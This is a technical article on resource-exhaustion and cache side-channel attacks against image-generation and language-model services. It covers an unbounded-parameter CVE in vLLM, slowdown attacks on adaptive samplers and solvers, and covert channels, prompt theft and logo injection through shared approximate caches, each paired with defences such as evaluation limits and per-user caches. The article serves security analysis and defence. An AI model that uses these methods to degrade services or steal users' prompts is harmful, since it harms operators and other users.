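The settings in the example all had a maximum, but one in vLLM, a widely used server for language models, did not. The parameter *n* sets how many answers the server generates for the same prompt, much as an image service lets users ask for several pictures. According to OSV's *vLLM* entry on the flaw (CVE-2026-34756), published in April 2026 in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the server checked that *n* was at least 1 but set no upper bound.

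The server copied each request *n* times in a loop, on the same thread that handled all connections. A single request with a very large *n* therefore made the server stop responding to everyone, including the automatic checks that tell other software whether it is still running. Meanwhile, the copies filled the memory at a rate of gigabytes per second until the operating system shut the server down. All this happened before the request reached the scheduler, so the GPU did no work on it.

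Version 0.19.0 fixes the flaw, which had been present since version 0.1.0. According to the OSV entry, an attacker needs no login, although its severity score is based on a user with basic access rights. The entry also lists services as exposed if they run vLLM behind a proxy (an intermediate server) without strictly checking the content of requests. A proxy that rejected large values of *n* would have blocked the attack even on an old version.

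A moderately large number can do damage in a different way. Suppose an image server accepted a request for 1,000 pictures at the settings in the fourth row of the table. The server could easily copy the request 1,000 times, but at 15,400 joules per picture, a GPU drawing about 400 watts would take nearly eleven hours to generate them. Nothing would crash, and the software would be doing what the user asked, so fixing the loop in the server would not help. The operator has to decide how many pictures to allow per request, and the limit may inconvenience some legitimate users.

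Most published flaws in image-generation software are in how it handles requests. OSV's *Unauthenticated DoS via Multipart Boundary in automatic1111/stable-diffusion-webui* (2025) describes a flaw in version 1.10.0 of the interface that splits prompts into chunks. When a browser uploads a file, it divides the message into parts separated by a string of characters called the boundary. The server mishandled excess characters after a boundary, so an attacker without an account or a prompt could send a malformed upload that used up the server's resources and made it unavailable to all users.

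InvokeAI, another interface for image models, had nearly the same flaw in version 5.0.1. AVID's *Denial of Service (DoS) in invoke-ai/invokeai (CVE-2024-10821)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, traces it to an infinite loop in the part of the server that receives uploaded images. The two descriptions are so similar that the programs may have shared the same upload code. Neither flaw involves diffusion, and any web server using such code could have failed the same way. Both entries give a severity of 7.5 out of 10, and neither lists a corrected version. A proxy that rejects malformed uploads could protect an affected server.

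In the third case, an invalid request to the image-generation address of imaginAIry, a Python program for generating images, stopped the whole server. OSV's *imaginAIry Denial of Service (DoS) vulnerability* (2026) reports the flaw in versions up to 15.0.0 and lists no corrected version. The terminal showed "KILLED", which usually means that the operating system ended the process, often because memory had run out. This case is harder to classify because the entry does not identify what made the request invalid. An oversized setting could have caused the crash, in which case the flaw would resemble the one in vLLM.

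## Samplers that choose the number of steps as they run

Neighbouring denoising steps often produce nearly the same noise estimate, so a generator that runs its network at every step repeats much of its work. Some samplers avoid this by checking during the run how much the image is still changing. The number of network calls then depends on the image, and therefore on the prompt.

A skipping sampler starts from a planned list of steps and reuses an earlier result at some of them, so an attacker can at most make it do all the planned work. An error-controlled solver instead chooses the size of each step from an estimate of the error, so its total work is not set in advance.

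The evaluation is the useful unit for comparing these samplers. One evaluation is one new noise estimate from the network, including both passes if guidance is on.

### Skipping when little has changed

*Training-Free Adaptive Diffusion with Bounded Difference Approximation Strategy* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a skipping sampler called AdaptiveDiffusion. It updates the latent at all 50 planned steps, but at some of them it reuses the previous noise estimate. These steps take almost no time.

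To determine when reuse is safe, the sampler compares the last three changes in the latent. With Δₜ = *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₊₁ for the change that produced latent *x*ₜ, it runs the network at the next step if

‖Δₜ₋₁ − 2Δₜ + Δₜ₊₁‖ ≥ δ‖Δₜ‖

and otherwise reuses the old estimate. The double bars stand for the overall size of a change, and δ is a threshold that the operator sets, 0.01 in the main image tests. The left side is zero when the changes grow or shrink at a steady rate. If the latent were a single number and its last three changes were 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04, the left side would be 0 and the sampler would skip the network. With changes of 1.00, 1.02 and 1.10, the left side would be 0.06, well above the limit of 0.0102, and the network would run.

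Ye and colleagues chose this rule by comparing it with a slow search that repeatedly dropped the evaluation whose removal changed the image least. Simpler signals, such as the size of the last change, showed little relation to the skips the search found. The chosen rule matched those skips significantly better than chance when the number of skips was moderate, but not when it was very small or very large.

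To limit errors from reuse, the sampler always runs the network at the first three steps. It also never reuses an estimate more than four times in a row, because the errors add up. A 50-step run therefore needs between about 12 and 50 network evaluations.

On Stable Diffusion XL with COCO captions, AdaptiveDiffusion doubled the average speed. Raising the threshold δ increases the speed but makes the images differ more from those of the full run. At δ = 0.005, the speed-up was 1.38-fold and the images were almost identical to those of the full run, with an LPIPS difference of 0.023. At δ = 0.02, the speed-up was 3.06-fold and the LPIPS difference was 0.289.

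### Caching inside the network

Other methods store values from inside the network during a run. *SoftCache* (Malnick, Orenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Nearly all the computation in an evaluation happens in a large stack of layers, so the cache stores what the stack added to its input. At a later step, the sampler can skip the stack and add the stored amount again.

The stored amount becomes less accurate as the picture develops. A dynamic cache estimates how inaccurate it has become from a measurement that takes little compute and is made before the stack runs. The cache adds up the relative changes in this measurement since the last full evaluation. When the total *A* reaches a threshold τ, the stack runs again and *A* returns to zero.

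Earlier dynamic caches used *A* only to choose between running the stack and reusing the stored amount. SoftCache also uses the remaining margin to lengthen the step:

step length = planned length × (1 + 7 × (1 − *A*/τ))

Shortly after a full evaluation, when *A* is still small, a step can be nearly eight times its planned length. As *A* approaches τ, the steps shrink back to normal. After each jump, the sampler reduces the number of remaining steps by at least one and spaces them evenly. If every step needed a full evaluation, SoftCache would make no jumps and would be the same as the ordinary 50-step sampler.

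On FLUX, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, SoftCache cut the median denoising loop time from 15.5 seconds to between 2.2 and 4.1 seconds, depending on τ. Judging by the operation counts, the fastest setting needed about seven full evaluations out of 50.

AdaCache applies a similar idea to video. It skips steps when the network's internal values change little from one step to the next, according to *CHAI* (Cherian, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). A video with little motion therefore takes less computation than one with a lot of motion and complex changes. *CHAI*, which presents a rival system, also reports that the aggressive skipping drastically reduces quality.

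All of these caches last for a single run, so one user's request does not affect what another user's request can reuse.

### How much ordinary prompts differ

Ye and colleagues illustrate the effect of the prompt with two examples on Stable Diffusion XL. One prompt needed 20 of the 50 evaluations to produce an almost unchanged image, and the other needed 26, or 1.3 times as many. They picked the pair to show that prompts differ, so it is weak evidence of how often such a difference occurs. The 20-evaluation prompt seems to have been unusually easy, because most captions in their wider count on COCO needed about 26.

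Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *No Cache Left Idle*, found that the prompt has little effect on when the network's results change most between steps. For every prompt, the changes were large at the start and end of the run and small in the middle. They plot this pattern for ten random prompts on FLUX and report the same pattern on other prompt collections. They attribute it to the model's own denoising process and note that samplers which adapt to each prompt end up with similar schedules.

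The two findings are compatible. If the typical prompt needs 26 evaluations and an easy one needs 20, a fixed schedule of about 26 would suit nearly every prompt and waste six evaluations on the easy one. Wen and colleagues also looked at the shape of the curve rather than the number of evaluations each prompt needs, and two curves with the same shape can cross a threshold a different number of times.

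The savings probably vary more for video. Malnick and colleagues tested one video model on 100 prompts from a standard collection. They did not use the first 100 because 48 of those described still scenes, compared with 7.8% of the whole collection. Reusing earlier computation loses almost no quality when nothing moves, so those prompts would have made every cache in the comparison look better. A user who wants to avoid the savings could ask for a lot of movement, but many ordinary users do that too.

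### The ceiling of a skipping sampler

An attacker who prevented every skip in a 50-step run would cause 50 evaluations. That is 2.5 times as many as for the 20-evaluation prompt and about 1.9 times as many as for the typical COCO caption, which takes 26. Run time would increase by slightly smaller factors because of the fixed overhead.

The 2.5-fold limit is specific to this example. The more evaluations a sampler normally saves, the more an attacker can restore. If a method reports a speed-up over the full run, an attack could make a request take up to roughly that many times as long as an ordinary one.

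| Sampler and setting | Ordinary request | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveDiffusion, 50 planned steps | Easy example prompt, 20 evaluations | 2.5 |
| AdaptiveDiffusion, 50 planned steps | Typical COCO caption, about 26 evaluations | 1.9 |
| AdaptiveDiffusion, δ = 0.02 | Average COCO caption, by run time | 3.1 |
| SoftCache, slowest of three settings | Median prompt, by loop time | 3.8 |
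| SoftCache, fastest of three settings | Median prompt, by loop time | 6.9 |

At the ceiling of 50 evaluations, the provider does the same work as it would without the shortcut. A provider that bought enough GPUs for all 50 would lose only the savings, but one that relied on a nearly sevenfold speed-up and bought a seventh as many GPUs would be much more exposed to denial of service.

The ceiling may be very hard to reach. SoftCache with τ = 0.8 would run a full evaluation at every step only if the reading changed by at least 80% from each step to the next. Across 100 ordinary FLUX prompts, a separate guard that blocks jumps after a change of more than 18% took effect at only 302 of 5,000 planned steps. That count understates how often large changes occur, because it excludes the opening steps and those at which the stack ran anyway, but a change of 80% at every step would still be far from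 normal.

An attacker could try for a smaller slowdown. The stack runs roughly once each time the accumulated change reaches τ, so a prompt that doubled the total change would about double the number of evaluations. At the fastest setting, this would mean about 14 evaluations instead of seven, still far below 50.

The ceiling also leaves out the time spent checking whether to skip an evaluation. In *Difflet*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a serving system for Amazon's Trainium2 chips. When an ordinary processor computed the caching signal for the video model Wan, the denoising loop took 11% longer than with no caching. They solved the problem by moving the check onto the Trainium2 chip, where a small program returns one number per step. An operator who measures the full run with caching turned off could therefore underestimate the maximum run time.

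Ye and colleagues processed one image at a time because the sampler skips different steps for different prompts. If a server grouped several images and skipped a step only when every image could skip it, one prompt that allowed few skips would slow down the whole group. Grouping brings little benefit for image generation, so a server should lose little by processing images one at a time.

### Sampling as a differential equation

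An error-controlled solver treats denoising as a problem in calculus. A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes at every moment, and solving it means working out where the thing ends up. For diffusion, Malnick and colleagues write

d*x*/d*t* = *v*(*x*, *t*)

where *x* is the latent and *t* is the progress of the run, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture. This *t* counts up, unlike the step numbers used earlier. The velocity *v* gives the direction and speed at which the latent should move. FLUX's network is trained to output it directly, and for models that estimate noise, a short formula converts the estimate into a velocity.

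The simplest way to follow the equation is Euler's method, which moves in a straight line for a step of length *h*:

new *x* = *x* + *h* × *v*(*x*, *t*)

The true path usually curves, so each straight step misses it slightly. Shorter steps reduce this error but require more evaluations. An error-controlled solver takes short steps where the path curves sharply and long ones where it is nearly straight.

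To estimate the error, the solver computes each step in two ways, one more accurate than the other, and compares the results. Heun's method, for instance, first takes an Euler step with velocity *v*₁, then evaluates the velocity *v*₂ at the point it reached and repeats the step with the average of the two. The gap between the Euler and Heun results is

error = (*h*/2) × ‖*v*₂ − *v*₁‖

If the error is within a chosen tolerance, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it discards the result and tries again with a smaller *h*. For this pair of methods the error grows roughly with the square of the step length, so a suitable new length is

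new *h* = *h* × √(tolerance / error)

which software usually reduces a little for safety. An error four times the tolerance halves the step. Each accepted step takes two evaluations, and a rejected attempt wastes at least one.

### Why an uncapped solver has no such ceiling

The same reasoning gives the total number of steps. Let *c*(*t*) be the size of the path's acceleration, meaning how quickly the velocity changes along it. The error of a step is then about *h*² × *c*/2. The longest step within the tolerance has *h* = √(2 × tolerance / *c*), and adding up such steps over the whole run gives

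number of steps ≈ ∫₀¹ √(*c*(*t*) / (2 × tolerance)) d*t*

If a prompt made *c* four times as large throughout the run, the solver would take twice as many steps, and if it made *c* a hundred times as large, ten times as many. The formula has no planned maximum number of steps, whereas a skipping sampler has one, such as 50. The acceleration in a real network presumably has an upper limit, so the run would eventually end, but the operator would not know in advance how long that could take.

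Guidance strength may also affect the run time here, unlike in a fixed-step sampler. If a higher strength makes the velocity change more sharply along the path, the solver has to take shorter steps. A user who can set the guidance strength might therefore slow down the run without finding an unusual prompt. This is an inference from the formula, and the effect would need to be measured.

Researchers have used error control for diffusion sampling, but Malnick and colleagues point out that estimating the error takes several evaluations per step, which is the work that caching is meant to avoid. In a comparison by Ye and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an adaptive version of DPM-Solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average, 1.25 times as fast as the standard run. AdaptiveDiffusion took 2.8 seconds and stayed closer to the original images. The adaptive DPM-Solver, which has the weaker limit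 on run time, was also slower in ordinary use, so operators have little reason to choose it for speed.

### Attacks on similar systems

The closest published attack is on neural ordinary differential equations, which are networks that compute their output by solving a differential equation that starts from the input. Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed in *AntiNODE* that the solving time can vary greatly because the solvers are adaptive. Their attack modifies the input so that the solver takes more steps. Gu and colleagues report that latency was 335% higher than for harmless inputs, or about 4.4 times as high.

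*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) describes a related attack, which is meant to test the stability of the solver's choices, not to slow it down. The attack uses gradients to make small changes to the input until the error estimate in the first or second step crosses the nearest threshold, in either direction, and the solver chooses a different step length. This supports the mechanism behind *AntiNODE*, since an attacker who can push the error estimate up can make the steps shorter.

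More research has been done on early-exit networks, which have extra outputs at intermediate layers and stop as soon as one of them is confident enough. An attacker keeps the confidence low so that the input passes through the remaining layers. Gu and colleagues describe several such attacks. GradAuto, which targets networks that vary their depth or width, restored on average 100% of the computation that these networks had saved by adapting. Attackers can therefore force some adaptive systems to use their maximum computation in practice.

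The results of DeepSloth, another early-exit attack, show how much a relative slowdown depends on the ordinary latency. In one test, the first part of a network ran on a small device and the rest on a cloud server. The attack raised latency to about 11 milliseconds on both image collections. This was about 22 times the ordinary latency on one collection but only 1.5 times on the other, because ordinary images from the first collection left the network early much more often.

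Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey presented at the USENIX Security conference, sort attacks on adaptive systems by whether the attacker increases the computation in each run of the network, the number of runs, or the number of outputs that later stages must process. *AESOP* (2026), a study of attacks on chains of models, uses much the same division and gives early exits as an example of varying computation within a run. An attack on a diffusion sampler would mainly raise the number of runs. But some caches also vary the work within a run. The full system by Wen and colleagues refreshes selected layers and parts of the image, and they found that the best choice of parts depends strongly on the picture.

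The September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues lists no attacks on diffusion samplers in its tables of representative attacks. The tables are only a selection, so such attacks may still exist.

### Would these attacks work on an image service?

In AntiNODE, the attacker changes the equation's starting point. In a diffusion model, this is random noise, which the service normally draws itself. The prompt influences the velocity at every step, but the user cannot adjust individual numbers in the latent. Some services let users choose a seed, the number that determines the noise. An attacker could then try many seeds and keep the slowest, but could not design a starting point.

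Image editing gives the user more control. If a service starts from an uploaded picture with some noise added, the user can make tiny changes to the picture, much as in the attacks on classifiers. The added noise may mask these changes, so a successful attack would have to work across many random draws of the noise.

Attackers of text-to-image services have to choose words, which do not vary continuously, but attacks on language models have succeeded despite this obstacle. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that slow early-exit language models by changing text, one of them by up to fivefold. Another study, WAFFLE, found phrases that slowed such models regardless of the rest of the input. Some attacks intended only to make a language model misclassify a text also slowed it down. The search by Du and colleagues for prompts that remove a subject from the image shows that gradients can guide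 the choice of words through an entire image generator too.

An attacker would still face the U-shaped curve. If the model largely determines how much changes at each step, rewording the prompt may not raise the number of evaluations much. Early-exit classifiers are probably easier targets because their confidence can differ greatly between inputs, and a small change to the input can reverse it. However, the weak effect of ordinary prompts is only indirect evidence, because an attacker would search for an unusual prompt.

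An attacker who practised on an open model would also have to guess the service's sampler settings, since a prompt that stays just above one threshold may fall below another.

The evidence therefore suggests that attacks on skipping samplers are possible but limited. The largest possible slowdown factor is known in advance, and ordinary prompts seem to use a narrow part of the range. An uncapped error-controlled solver is a more serious concern, because AntiNODE demonstrates an attack that slows this mechanism and nothing in the solver's design limits the slowdown.

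### Limiting evaluations

The most direct defence is to count evaluations and stop at a fixed number. Gu and colleagues stress that a limit must apply before the heavy computation, and a counter inside the denoising loop meets this requirement. The count must include rejected attempts, since a limit on accepted steps alone would let the solver keep retrying. This defence doesn't depend on detecting attacks, so an attacker cannot get past it by making a prompt look harmless.

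A limit makes pictures less accurate for ordinary requests that need more evaluations than it allows. If an operator of AdaptiveDiffusion sets the limit at 30 evaluations, the largest factor drops from 1.9 to about 1.15 relative to the typical COCO caption, and from 2.5 to 1.5 relative to the 20-evaluation prompt, but a picture that needs 35 evaluations would come out less accurate.

If an error-controlled solver stopped as soon as it reached its evaluation limit, the user would receive a noisy, unfinished picture. It could instead reserve its last few evaluations to finish the run in large fixed steps, ignoring the tolerance. The picture might lose detail, but the request would finish within a known time. A looser tolerance would also lower the usual number of evaluations, but it would not set a maximum.

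Detection seems less dependable. Gu and colleagues report that rewriting the input with a conversational model worked fairly well against attacks that slow early-exit language models, but training the models on attack examples failed. Many image services already rewrite prompts, which might disrupt an attacker's carefully chosen wording. But an attacker who knew about the rewriting could include it in the search for a prompt, so rewriting does not replace a limit.

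### Returning to a fixed schedule

An operator can also use a step schedule that doesn't depend on the prompt. Wen and colleagues use a small set of example prompts to choose which steps to skip, then apply the same schedule to every request. If no other shortcut in the system depends on the picture, all requests with the same settings take the same number of evaluations, and the amplification factor is 1.

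Running fewer ordinary steps would have the same effect on security but would reduce image quality more. Wen and colleagues used ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer, to compare several options for FLUX at about the same speed.

| Method | Depends on the prompt? | Speed-up | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, 50 steps | No | 1 | 0.989 |
| Ordinary run, 10 steps | No | 4.75 | 0.788 |
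| TeaCache, a dynamic cache | Yes | 4.58 | 0.862 |
| Fixed skipping schedule by Wen and colleagues | No | 4.69 | 0.981 |

In this test the fixed schedule was better than the dynamic cache, so the operator would lose nothing by choosing it. Malnick and colleagues got a result less favourable to fixed schedules when they compared two newer methods, SoftCache and DPCache. DPCache fixes its full evaluations in advance. They measured how closely each method reproduced the image from the full run using PSNR, a score for pixel-by-pixel similarity in which higher is better. SoftCache scored 23.2 decibels at a 3.8-fold speed-up, compared with 21.3 for DPCache at 3.5-fold. At the fastest settings, close to sevenfold, SoftCache scored 18.6 and DPCache scored 14.8.

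Each team was testing its own method, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also measured different things. Malnick and colleagues found no significant difference in ImageReward scores between SoftCache and DPCache at the two lower speeds. A fixed schedule may therefore produce a different picture from the full run without making it worse. At moderate speeds, an operator can probably get most of the savings and keep run time constant, but at the fastest settings a dynamic cache with a limit on its evaluations is still the better choice.

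## Caches that reuse work from similar prompts

An approximate cache keeps half-finished images between requests, whereas the caches inside a sampler last for a single run. A new prompt can start from work done for another user, so the time a request takes depends partly on what other people have already requested.

### How NIRVANA skips steps

Agarwal, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Caching for Efficiently Serving Diffusion Models*, introduced NIRVANA, a caching system from Adobe. It first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. A database then finds the stored prompt with the highest cosine similarity:

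similarity = (*p* · *c*) / (‖*p*‖ × ‖*c*‖)

Here *p* is the embedding of the new prompt and *c* is the embedding of the stored one. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. A similarity above 0.65 counts as a hit.

For each stored prompt, the cache holds the latents from after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of the 50 denoising steps. The more similar the two prompts are, the later the latent that NIRVANA picks. The model then runs the remaining steps with the new prompt. If *K* is the number of skipped steps, the run times are

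hit: search + retrieval + full run × (50 − *K*)/50

miss: search + full run

The search takes about 0.1 seconds, while a full run takes several seconds. To avoid pointless searches, a small classifier first predicts whether the database holds a match.

NIRVANA never skips more than half the steps, because after that point the new prompt can no longer change the picture much. The salmon experiment by Du and colleagues suggested that the layout settles first, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the colours settle within about 40% of the steps. In one example, an unfinished image of a brown horse could still become a white horse after 10 steps, but not after 15.

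On prompts from real users, NIRVANA found a match for 88% of requests but saved only 21% of the GPU time, which implies that a match skips about 12 of the 50 steps on average. Only 8% of requests skipped 25 steps.

The savings depend on how much users' prompts resemble each other. When Cherian and colleagues compared 2,000 real prompts for video generators with caches of 100 to 1,000 earlier ones, they found very little similarity. A cache of this kind would save little work on such requests, so an attacker who defeated it would add little work.

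### Adding and removing entries

After every miss, NIRVANA stores the five latents from the new run. Once the cache is full, it first removes the five latents with the lowest scores:

score = number of uses × step at which the latent was saved

A latent from step 25 with 100 uses scores 2,500, while one from step 5 with 200 uses scores 1,000. The cache evicts the step-5 latent first, even though more requests have used it, because each use saves so little work. At full size, the cache holds about 1.5 million latents from 300,000 prompts.

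*MoDM* (Xia, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) stores finished images instead of latents. On a hit, it skips up to 30 of the 50 steps by adding noise to the stored image and having a small model run the rest. On a miss, a large model runs all 50. The difference between a hit and a miss is therefore larger than in NIRVANA.

### Reading the cache through response times

In *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Sun, Jie and Liu (2025) examined what users can learn from such a cache. They built a replica of NIRVANA on a rented cloud server and sent it requests from a computer more than 600 km away. The server ran FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, each with 30 steps.

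On an H100 GPU, skipping 10% of the steps shortened the response time by 0.92 seconds for FLUX and 0.48 seconds for Stable Diffusion 3. These differences were large enough to detect despite variation in network delay, so a user could tell whether a prompt had hit the cache and roughly how similar the stored prompt was. The user could also look for clues in the image, because images that start from the same latent tend to share a layout.

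Sun and colleagues used these two clues in three attacks. The first was a covert channel, a way for two users to exchange messages without contacting each other. The sender submits a prompt that contains a very rare word and asks for a dog. Later, the receiver submits a prompt with the same word but no dog. If the reply is fast and the picture contains a dog, the receiver reads a 1, and otherwise a 0. With FLUX, 97.8% of the bits arrived correctly, and the sender's entries stayed in the cache for up to 44 hours.

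They also reconstructed other users' prompts by sending many test prompts and grouping those that seemed to hit the same entry. Recovering a prompt took a median of 4,385 test prompts. They then added logos to stolen prompts and placed the results in the cache. In a simulation with FLUX and a million user prompts, about 3,600 requests hit one of these entries, and 2,100 of the resulting images showed a logo that the user had not asked for.

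Every prompt that the sender built around a rare word missed the existing cache, so forcing a miss seems to be easy. This bears on availability, but the study did not test a denial-of-service attack or measure whether other users had to wait longer.

### What a miss adds

The following estimates of the effect on availability are inferences from the two designs, not published results. A miss in NIRVANA takes 50 steps and the fastest hit takes 25, so the amplification factor relative to a hit is at most about 2. Sun and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds for a miss with FLUX. Skipping half the steps would save 4.6 seconds, which gives a factor of 1.9.

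Comparing a miss with the fastest hit overstates how much an attacker can slow the system, because few requests skip that much work. Agarwal and colleagues measured an average of 6.9 seconds with the cache and 8.6 seconds without it, so a miss takes only about 1.25 times as long as the average request. The most an attacker can force is a full run, as with a skipping sampler, plus a short search.

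Misses also raise the average work per request. With a hit rate *H*, the average is

mean steps = *H* × steps on a hit + (1 − *H*) × 50

The table shows three caches, each at NIRVANA's hit rate of 88% and at half that rate. The second cache is hypothetical. The third resembles MoDM at its largest skip, where a hit takes 20 steps on the small model. These count as 6.7 steps on the large model, assuming that a small-model step takes a third as long.

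| Cache | Mean at 88% hits | Mean at 44% hits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIRVANA, average hit skips 12 steps | 39.4 steps | 44.7 steps | 1.13-fold |
| Every hit skips 25 steps | 28 steps | 39 steps | 1.4-fold |
| Hits go to a small model | 11.9 steps | 30.9 steps | 2.6-fold |

Halving NIRVANA's hit rate increases its average work by only 13%, because each hit saves little. As with samplers that skip steps, a cache that saves more work is more exposed.

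An attacker could halve the overall hit rate by sending as many requests as everyone else combined, all of them cache misses. For NIRVANA, this would increase the total work about 2.3-fold. Most of the increase would come from the number of requests, since the same number of ordinary prompts would double the work.

### Pushing out other users' entries

Unusual prompts could do more lasting harm if they displaced entries that save work for other users. Each miss adds five latents to the cache, so a stream of unrelated prompts might gradually fill it with latents that no one else can use.

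Filling NIRVANA's cache this way would take about 300,000 misses, or 30 days on one GPU at 8.6 seconds each. If the cache saved nothing afterwards, each ordinary request would need extra work equal to 21% of a full run. About 1.4 million requests would have to arrive before this extra work matched the work of the attack. Ordinary misses would have refilled much of the cache long before then.

Even a very small cache is useful, which further limits the damage. Agarwal and colleagues found that a cache of 1.5 million latents saved 23% of GPU time, while one of 1,500 latents still saved 12%. An attacker who left only a thousandth of the useful entries might therefore remove only about half the savings. This estimate somewhat favors the defender, because the small cache contained only entries from ordinary traffic.

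The eviction rule also protects popular entries, because a latent with many uses has a high score. When Sun and colleagues tested the logo attack, their entries received fewer hits under NIRVANA's rule than under rules that remove the oldest or least recently used entry, because the popular entries they were meant to replace stayed in the cache longer.

However, an attacker can raise the score of a useless entry by repeating the prompt. Each repeat is a hit that can skip 25 steps, so it adds 25 points and needs only half the computation of a full run. Matching a popular entry with 100 uses would take about 100 such requests. Useless entries can also persist without these repeats. The covert-channel entries, which ordinary users hardly ever hit, lasted longer under NIRVANA's rule than under the other two.

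Displacement would be more effective against a cache like MoDM, which removes the oldest images first regardless of their popularity. Replacing 100,000 stored images would take 100,000 full runs. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, losing all hits would add 38 steps to the average ordinary request. After about 130,000 ordinary requests, this extra work would equal the work of the attacker's runs.

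The closest tested attack is on web caches, which store copies of pages and files. In *Web Cache Overflow*, Golinelli, Onarlioglu and Crispo (2026) filled such caches with copies of a single file, each stored under a slightly different address. In five widely used programs, the hit rate for simulated ordinary traffic fell from 55% to between 0.5% and 33%. On Squid, the only program where they compared eviction rules, the hit rate during the attack was similar under all four rules, at 34–37%.

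This suggests that operators should not rely on the eviction rule alone, but an image cache is harder to fill with false entries than a web cache. A web attacker can often make the server store a large file without downloading it. With a 1-gigabyte cache, each megabyte of attack traffic caused 74 megabytes of extra traffic to the main server. With a 100-gigabyte cache, it caused only 2.1 megabytes, and four large content delivery companies told Golinelli and colleagues that the attack would not be feasible at their scale. In an image cache, each false entry requires a complete generation, which counts towards the user's request limit and already occupies a GPU. For NIRVANA, pushing useful entries out of the cache would therefore add little to the damage of an ordinary flood of requests.

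### Separating users' caches

Sun and colleagues propose three defences but do not test them. The first is to choose at random among several suitable cache entries. This would make a particular entry harder to hit, but it would probably save fewer steps because the chosen entry would often be less similar to the prompt. The second is to filter logos out of prompts and images, which adds a check to each request and would not reduce cache misses. The third is to slow down or block users who flood the system. This would help against displacement as well as prompt theft, and it need not slow other users unless they are wrongly flagged.

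A more thorough defence is to give each user a separate cache with a size limit. One user's prompts could not then displace another's entries, and nobody could use timing to read other people's prompts. An attacker could still force misses, but each miss would take no longer than a run without a cache.

Language-model services face a similar choice, because their servers store the processed beginnings of earlier prompts. OpenAI and DeepSeek separate these caches by user, according to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025). Full separation can reduce how much work a server handles. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) cites results in which SafeKV, a system that isolates only sensitive entries, handled up to 2.66 times as much work as a fully separated cache.

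NIRVANA would lose much less. Even if separating users' caches removed every hit, average GPU time would rise only 1.27-fold, because the cache saves just 21%. The actual loss should be lower, because Agarwal and colleagues found that many users send several very similar prompts within an hour. They also found considerable similarity between different users' prompts, so separation would lose some useful matches, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

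A compromise that takes less computation would be to share the cache but limit how many entries each account may add. Another is to fill the cache from a public image collection, which *Semantic-Aware Caching for Efficient Image Generation in Edge Computing* (2025) proposes as a way to avoid starting with an empty cache. If users' requests never changed such a cache, attackers could not steal private prompts from it or displace its entries. The savings would then depend on how well the collection matched what users ask for.

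### Hiding the time difference

The service could also delay each hit's result until a miss would have finished. In the covert-channel test, FLUX took 8.2 seconds on a hit and 9.8 on a miss, so each hit would arrive about 1.6 seconds later. *Mirage* (2026), a study of language-model caches, notes that because miss times vary, hiding the difference completely means delaying every hit to the slow end of their range. The provider would still save computation if the GPU moved on to the next request during the delay, but users would no longer get their images sooner.

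Even this may not hide a cache hit. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) showed that when a language-model server skips work for one request, the requests waiting behind it finish earlier. An attacker can therefore detect a hit by timing other requests. On an otherwise idle server, random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time difference to hide it well. If the same ratio held for FLUX, hiding a difference of 1.6 seconds would require delays averaging at least 14 seconds, which is longer than generating the image from scratch.

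Hiding response times also would not fully protect image caches. Sun and colleagues point out that their attacks can work without timing, though less efficiently, because an attacker can tell from the layout of the picture which prompts share an entry. Hiding response times would not reduce the load from cache misses either, since an attacker can force misses by using rare words and does not need to time the replies.

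## Services that try a small model before a large one

A cascade tries a small, fast model first and calls a large one only if the result looks poor. A prompt can therefore take two full runs, compared with one for a prompt that misses a cache. The prompt influences whether the large model runs, which can take more than ten times as long as the small one.

### How DiffServe judges the first picture

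*DiffServe* (Ahmad, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cascade for image generators. Every prompt goes first to a GPU that runs a small model, such as SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates an image in a single step. A separate network, the discriminator, scores the image from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the user receives the image. If not, the prompt goes to another GPU, where a large model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts again and runs 50 steps. The user receives this second image without another check.

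The team trained the discriminator to tell generated images from those in reference collections such as COCO, so a high score means a picture resembles the reference images. Its input is only the picture, not the prompt. The team also tried two standard scores for how well a picture matches its prompt, but using them to choose which prompts to send to the larger model worked less well than choosing at random.

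### How much longer a rejected prompt takes

On an A100 GPU, SD-Turbo takes about 0.1 seconds per image and Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 1.78. A prompt therefore takes about 0.1 seconds if the discriminator accepts the SD-Turbo image. If the discriminator rejects it, the service also runs Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the prompt takes 1.88 seconds, or 18.8 times as long. These totals leave out the 10 milliseconds the discriminator needs. For SDXL-Lightning (0.5 seconds) followed by SDXL (6 seconds), the factor is 13.

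These factors compare a rejected prompt with an accepted one, but many ordinary prompts are rejected too. If the small model takes *s* seconds, the large one takes *L*, and a share *p* of ordinary prompts goes onward, then

mean run time = *s* + *p* × *L*

factor against the mean = (*s* + *L*) / (*s* + *p* × *L*)

| Share of ordinary prompts sent onward | SD-Turbo, then Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL-Lightning, then SDXL |
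|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If half of ordinary prompts go on to the large model, the first pair's mean is 0.99 seconds, so a rejected prompt takes only 1.9 times the mean. Gu and colleagues recommend the median as the baseline. For the first pair, the ratio of a rejected prompt's time to the median is 18.8 if fewer than half of ordinary prompts go on to the large model, and 1 if more than half do.

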